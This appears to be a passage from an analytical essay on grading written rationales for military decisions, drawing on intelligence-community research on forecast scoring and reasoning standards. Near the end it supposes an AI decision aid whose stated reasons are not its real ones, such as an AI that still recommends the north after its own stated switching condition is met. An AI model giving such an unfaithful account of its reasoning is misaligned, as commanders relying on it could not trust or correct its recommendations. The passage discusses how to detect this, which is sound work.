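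Forecasts expressed in words are also hard to score. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared intelligence reports with a prediction market, in which analysts bet on events, and concluded that the market was more accurate. To get probabilities from the reports, they had five analysts read them and infer what the writers meant. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on the study, argues that these inferred forecasts closely followed the readers' own opinions. If so, the comparison may have measured the readers' accuracy as much as that of the reports. A rationale that states its probability as a number avoids this problem because no one has to infer it.

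### Whether better grades mean better judgments

Marcoci and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the directive: that graders can apply the standards consistently, that high marks reflect good reasoning, and that good reasoning produces accurate judgments. They found some support for the first two, at least after training, but did not test the third.

Mandel and Tetlock are more sceptical. They argue that the agencies adopted structured techniques to help analysts avoid bias because influential people endorsed the techniques, not because anyone had shown that they worked. In one experiment they cite, analysts trained to use a well-known technique for comparing hypotheses gave less consistent probabilities than colleagues without the training.

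The closest thing to a direct test is a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored in 2014 and 2015. The organisers taught 1,850 people the same methods and asked them up to 137 questions about world events over ten months. They judged some participants only on accuracy, some only on how they reached their forecasts, including the quality of their written reasons, and some on both. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), the combined forecasts of those judged only on accuracy scored 0.28, those judged on both 0.30, and those judged only on their reasoning 0.33.

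Grading reasons alone therefore gave the worst of the three results. The organisers' measure of good reasoning was crude, since half of it came from counts of things like links and updates, and a better measure might have helped more. The type of task may also matter. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people held accountable for their process showed better judgment than people held accountable for their results on simple tasks, but not on complex ones.

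This evidence suggests that armies should score forecasts wherever they can and not rely on grades for reasoning. It is weaker evidence against requiring reasons at all, because the tournament measured forecast accuracy, and a commander also needs a rationale to see what a plan sacrifices and to let others look for its mistakes.

### What the standard would cost

The most obvious drawback is the time the standard takes to apply. A staff that plans for days can write half a page on each option, but nobody can write or read six elements in the 72 seconds that the Army's target pace allows for a strike decision. The directive lets agencies adapt its standards to the time available, and an army could do the same. For each type of target, commanders could decide in advance the aim, the required confidence and the reasons for calling off an attack. The person approving a strike would then check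 the evidence, its date and the main assumption. For decisions made too fast for even those checks, Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, recommends after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed.

Grading also takes time. Van Gelder notes that a grader who checks whether a report has covered every plausible alternative may have to do as much thinking as its writer, so he suggests looking for specific faults instead. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence* describes one such method, the Reasoning Stress Test, developed by researchers at the University of Melbourne. It includes no results, so it is unclear whether the method finds bad reasoning more reliably or only faster.

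Staffs may also start to write rationales to earn good marks. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that when the body count became a goal in Vietnam, US units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors. The paper cites a later study in which only 2% of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. If an officer's promotion depended on marks for rationales, staffs would learn to produce polished ones after the real decision. Armies could reduce the temptation by keeping the marks out of personnel files and by recording when each rationale was written, so that nobody could improve it once the result was known.

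The standard could also weaken skills that commanders need. Experienced commanders often recognise what to do without comparing options, and may find it hard to explain their decision on a form. Van Gelder thinks the intelligence agencies' guide gets in the way of experts for similar reasons. Some graders in the 2019 experiment felt that the guide made them mark down analysts who tried something difficult and got it partly wrong more than those who had not tried. A commander under such a system might similarly choose the plan that is easiest to defend.

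Armies could limit this by accepting "I recognised the situation" as a reason only if the commander adds what they noticed and what they expect to happen next. Another officer can check both. Armies could also do most of the grading in training, where there is time to discuss the marks. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) proposes simulated planning exercises with compulsory periods of reflection, to reduce automation bias and strengthen officers' independent judgment.

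### What the list cannot test

A rationale can contain all six elements and still support a bad decision. Its writer may have left out an inconvenient fact that no grader knows about. Graders can see that a plan puts avoiding a six-hour delay above the safety of a village, but they cannot use the list to decide whether it should.

Above all, the list cannot show whether the stated reasons were the real ones. The staff in the example may have recommended the south because it knew the commander preferred it. The AI aid may have favoured the north because the report about it was better written. Rewriting either explanation could make it meet every item on the list without changing what caused the recommendation.

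Staff can test whether a report's wording influenced the aid by rewriting the report in plainer language and rerunning the request, but they can't make a human staff forget the first version and start again. In an exercise, an army could give the same problem to 20 staffs and tell half of them that the commander prefers the south. If those staffs recommended the south more often than the others, the preference would have influenced them as a group, but the army still wouldn't know which ones would have chosen it anyway.

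The last element on the list offers a limited check on both. If the AI aid's rationale lists an enemy company on the northern bank as a reason to switch to the south, but the aid still recommends the north after a drone finds one there, the stated condition was false. The same is true if a staff said it would switch and did not. If either does switch, the condition mattered, though unstated factors may have mattered too.
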